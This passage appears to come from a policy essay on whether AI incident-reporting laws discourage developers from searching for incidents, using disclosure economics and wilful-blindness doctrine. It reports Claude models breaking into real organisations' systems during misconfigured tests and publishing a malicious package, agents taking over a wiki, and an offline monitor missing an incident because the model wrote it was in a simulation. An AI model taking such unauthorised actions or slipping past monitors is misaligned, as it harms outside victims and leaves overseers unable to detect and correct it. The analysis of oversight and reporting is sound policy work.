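- Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns $25 million or $1 million, for an average of $13 million. An untested firm earns $9 million, so the test is worth $4 million.
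- Under voluntary disclosure, suppose that half of all firms test. Consumers then expect harm of about $5.33 from a silent firm, which earns $5.4 million. A firm that tests earns $25 million if the news is good and $5.4 million if it is bad, so the test is worth about $9.8 million.

With linear demand, the test is worth twice as much to society as to a firm under mandatory disclosure, provided that consumers learn the result. Its value to society here is $8 million. A test costing $6 million would be worth doing for society, but a firm would pay for it only if it could hide a bad result.

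Polinsky and Shavell proved that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, which reveals more favorable results, while mandatory disclosure protects consumers from buying products that firms know to be dangerous. They could not find a simple way to describe when each rule is better.

Strict liability, under which a firm must pay for all the harm its product causes however careful it was, changes the result. Consumers know they will be compensated, so they do not need to know the risk. The two disclosure rules then have the same effect, and the firm still wants to learn the risk so it can set its price. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) similarly concludes that, for accidents in general, strict liability gives people the right incentive to learn how dangerous their activities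 are. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, all firms take enough care to avoid liability, so their incentives to test are the same as if there were no liability.

In the earlier model, strict liability would increase S, the amount a company saves by finding an incident early. If S were $9 million or more, a company would look for incidents even if ignorance carried no penalty and reporting cost $10 million. But frontier developers generally do not know in advance whether a court would hold them liable for what their models do, and the harm from a catastrophe could exceed everything a company owns.

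#### How much of this applies to AI incidents

The core result carries over to AI fairly well: a company that must disclose bad news has less reason to look for it. The mechanism is different, though. Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model fear losing customers, while reports to California's Office of Emergency Services are confidential, so an AI developer has more to fear from officials and from the possibility that the news will get out.

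The argument for letting companies stay silent applies less well to AI incidents. It depends on the value of good news that firms would not otherwise have discovered, such as a test showing that a drug is safer than patients feared, whereas an incident report is always bad news. All of the AI laws allow a developer that searches and finds nothing to advertise this, which may benefit its customers, but a regulator that wants to stop an ongoing danger gains much more from hearing about the incidents.

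Two of the model's assumptions also matter. The first is that the state can find out, at least some of the time, whether a firm has the information. Polinsky and Shavell justify this by pointing to the state's power to issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. Officials who investigate an AI company have similar powers, but they have to know there is something to investigate. The second is that the state does not regulate testing. If it could regulate testing perfectly, Polinsky and Shavell say, mandatory disclosure would plainly be the better rule, since it could no longer discourage firms from testing.

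Actual testing rules are narrower than that. Polinsky and Shavell note that US bicycle makers must test how well the brakes work for a 150-pound rider, but don't have to test them for a heavier rider or check how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. A duty to monitor AI systems would have the same limitation. If it listed deception and unauthorised internet access, a company might monitor those closely and neglect behaviour the drafters had not thought of.

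### Wilful blindness

If courts applied the *Global-Tech* test for wilful blindness to an AI reporting law, it would cover the manager in the ambulance case who tells the engineer not to open the log, but not the company in the model, which thinks there is a 10% chance of an incident, well short of the high probability the test requires. Most decisions about monitoring would also fall outside the test, because companies make them long before any particular incident. A developer that decides to keep only a week of logs, or to leave a weekend shift unstaffed, has no specific fact in mind to avoid. Since recklessness is not enough, a company could know that it was taking an unjustified risk without being wilfully blind.

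The doctrine is still useful because it applies when a company has the most to gain from not looking. Suppose there is no penalty for ignorance and an alert raises the probability of an incident from 0.1 to 0.9. Not looking then costs $6.3 million on average, while looking and reporting costs $9.2 million, so ignorance saves $2.9 million, up from $0.5 million before the alert. But the company now believes that an incident is highly probable, and an instruction not to check would be a deliberate step to avoid finding out.

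But treating the company as if it knew does not by itself change the calculation much. It lets the state penalise a missing report, but a $1 million penalty with a 30% chance of exposure is small next to $2.9 million. In this example, the penalty would have to be about $11 million before the company preferred to look. Individual managers may weigh the choice differently, since they can lose their jobs or face charges if a prosecutor finds a message telling staff not to investigate.

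The other difficulty is proving that a company avoided looking on purpose, because it rarely needs to order anyone to stop. A manager can assign the engineer to more urgent work, or agree that someone should review the log and never set a date. A prosecutor would have to show that the manager did this to avoid learning the answer, which is hard when most companies really are short of engineers. New York's belief trigger reduces this problem once an alert is strong enough. The facts the company has already learned may support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred even if nobody opens the log, in which case the company's motive for not opening it does not matter.

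### False statements

A company that does not look for incidents may be tempted to imply that it does. New York bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that announces daily reviews of serious alerts but has nobody to read them could hardly claim that exemption.

The statement "We know of no critical safety incidents" is a harder case, since it can be true because the company has not checked. A reader would naturally take it to mean that the company looked and found nothing, so a regulator could argue that it is misleading and that a company without any monitoring could not reasonably have made it. That argument is plausible, but it applies only if the company chooses to make such a statement, and a cautious lawyer would advise the company to make fewer claims.

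Large developers have less room to avoid looking for incidents, because the law requires them to publish frameworks describing how they identify them, though the descriptions can be vague. Rules against false statements give companies a good reason to do what they have promised, but also some reason to promise less. A company that promises to review every high-severity alert within 24 hours risks a penalty if it misses one, whereas a promise to use "appropriate monitoring" is almost impossible to break.

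### Whistleblowers and outsiders

Whistleblowers and outside researchers raise q, the chance that an incident becomes public even if the company doesn't look for it. In the original example, with no penalty for ignorance, q would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.8 before the company chose to look. With a $20 million penalty, a q of about 0.27 is enough. Exposure and penalties work much better together, since the risk of exposure gives a company little reason to look if it faces no penalty for not having known.

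Employees are good at exposing things that somebody in the company has seen. An engineer who had read the falsified logs could use California's whistleblower protection, but staff have much less to report if the company never reads its logs. They can still report that nobody is monitoring, which may itself be a breach if the company's framework promised monitoring. But that is less likely to alarm an official than a transcript of a model deceiving its developer.

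Outsiders sometimes find what the developer has not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August from its own testing. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. The institute saw this because it was running the test. Nobody outside a company sees a test that the company runs alone, unless the model reaches somebody else's computers and the owner notices.

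### What Anthropic found when it looked

Victims often do not notice incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company suspended all its cybersecurity tests that day and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open and the model broke into a real organisation's systems.

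The most serious intrusion reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic tried to inform the three organisations on 27 July and reached two of them. Neither had detected anything.

This case shows that companies sometimes choose to find out. The victims had not complained, and Anthropic had reason to think that its logs might contain something embarrassing, but it checked them anyway and published the result within ten days of OpenAI's announcement. It also urged other developers to do the same.

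Anthropic's decision to conduct the review is weaker evidence about whether reporting laws discourage companies from looking. If its lawyers read SB 53 as narrowly as OES did in OpenAI's case, they would have expected no legal duty to report anything the review found. The review would then have carried almost none of the reporting burden that is supposed to discourage companies. A fairer test would be whether a company searches for incidents it knows it would have to report.

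Anthropic also had unusually strong reasons to look that week. Customers and officials were bound to ask every large developer whether the same thing had happened there. A company could explain its incidents on its own terms if it found them itself, and it would have looked careless if it said it had not checked. In the model, OpenAI's disclosure raised p, q and S at the same time.

#### How thorough the search was

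The AI agent Anthropic used for its first search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic said in a later assessment that it had relied on the agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. It came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which it had engaged to investigate, and found a fourth incident, from January.

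The logs of that incident had therefore existed for about seven months. Anthropic conceded in July that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped. This shows that the company had not looked hard enough, but it is not evidence that the company had avoided looking. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that a reporting law discouraged it from looking harder.

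After the fourth discovery, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Human reviewers could not have read that many transcripts in a reasonable time. AI has made such searches much more practical, which weakens the argument that companies cannot afford them.

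Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring tools would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a set of offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the malicious package. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this led the monitor to classify the activity as causing no real harm. A developer could run such a monitor in good faith and still never learn of the incident.

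The assessment also corrected Anthropic's first account. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends), largely because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. If an incident counted as discovered only once the company knew what kind of behaviour it involved, Anthropic would have discovered these incidents several weeks after it found the transcripts.

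### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's monitoring in a separate project. In August 2026, the company produced a risk report arguing that the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do more damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

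They had a much less favourable view of the company's ability to find problems. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report also included an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

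Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. The reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions, which were unflattering, so the veto probably did not distort the result. A company with worse monitoring might not have agreed to the review, or might have used its veto.

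If experts consider the monitoring inadequate at a company that publishes long risk reports and invites reviewers, a law triggered by actual knowledge will miss incidents even at developers that want to find them. Monitoring can be inadequate without any incentive to avoid knowing, because it is difficult and the engineers who could build better tools have other work that brings in more money. A duty to look would help with this kind of neglect as well as with deliberate avoidance.

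The review also shows why access to internal documents would help an authority. The public version of the risk report made the monitoring look better than the full version did. An official who relied on published frameworks and public reports would have been somewhat misled, even though no one had made a false statement.

### Whether any AI developer has avoided looking

No AI developer is known to have avoided looking for incidents because of a reporting law. The failures that came to light in 2026 were of other kinds. OpenAI's staff saw warnings before the Hugging Face break-in but did not grasp how serious they were. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* that OpenAI also seems to have known about its agents' takeover of an old German-language wiki for months before it became public. If so, the company was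 slow to share what it knew. Anthropic had the evidence in its logs but had not searched them.

The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect. California and New York also define an incident so narrowly that few searches could turn up anything reportable, so developers have had little to gain from avoiding knowledge. That could change if California expands its reporting duty, as its Government Operations Agency recommended in November, or if Congress passes a law that also covers incidents that harmed nobody. A broader definition raises p, the chance that a search will find something the company must report, which makes looking less attractive in the model with no penalty for ignorance.

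Avoidance is also hard to detect, because a company that does not look produces no record of what it missed. For medical devices, Everhart and colleagues could measure delays only for events that manufacturers eventually reported, so a company that never searched its service records would seem to have reported on time. BD looked worse partly because it went back through its old records after an inspection.

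The effect of programmes that reward self-reporting is similarly hard to measure. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. If reports increase after a regulator makes such an offer, companies may be searching harder, or they may be reporting minor violations they already knew about. To tell these apart, a researcher needs an independent measure of how many violations there were, such as random inspections of both reporting and non-reporting companies.

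For AI, a regulator could study monitoring directly by comparing how much a developer spent on reviewing logs before and after a reporting duty began, or by comparing developers just above the 10²⁶ threshold with those just below it. Few companies are near the threshold, so the sample would be small. Internal documents would reveal more. A lawyer's email advising engineers to keep fewer logs because of SB 53 would be strong evidence. A subpoena could obtain the engineers' own discussions of what to monitor, but not always the legal advice.

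A legislature need not wait for that evidence, because it can weaken the incentive at little cost. Suppose, in the model, that a company that finds and reports its own incident pays only half the usual cost, while one that outsiders expose pays all of it. With no penalty for ignorance, the left side of the condition rises from −$0.3 million to $0.2 million, which equals the cost of looking. Cutting the cost for every company, including those that outsiders expose, would be less efficient, because the cost would have to fall below about $2.9 million to have the same effect.

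The rules could state that a prompt report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the EU's Code of Practice already does, and lower fines for companies that discover the problem themselves. They should not reduce compensation for victims, since having to pay for harm is one of a company's best reasons to look for it. The lower fines should also depend on a prompt report. Otherwise a company could find an incident, keep quiet, and claim the reduction once a journalist started asking about it.
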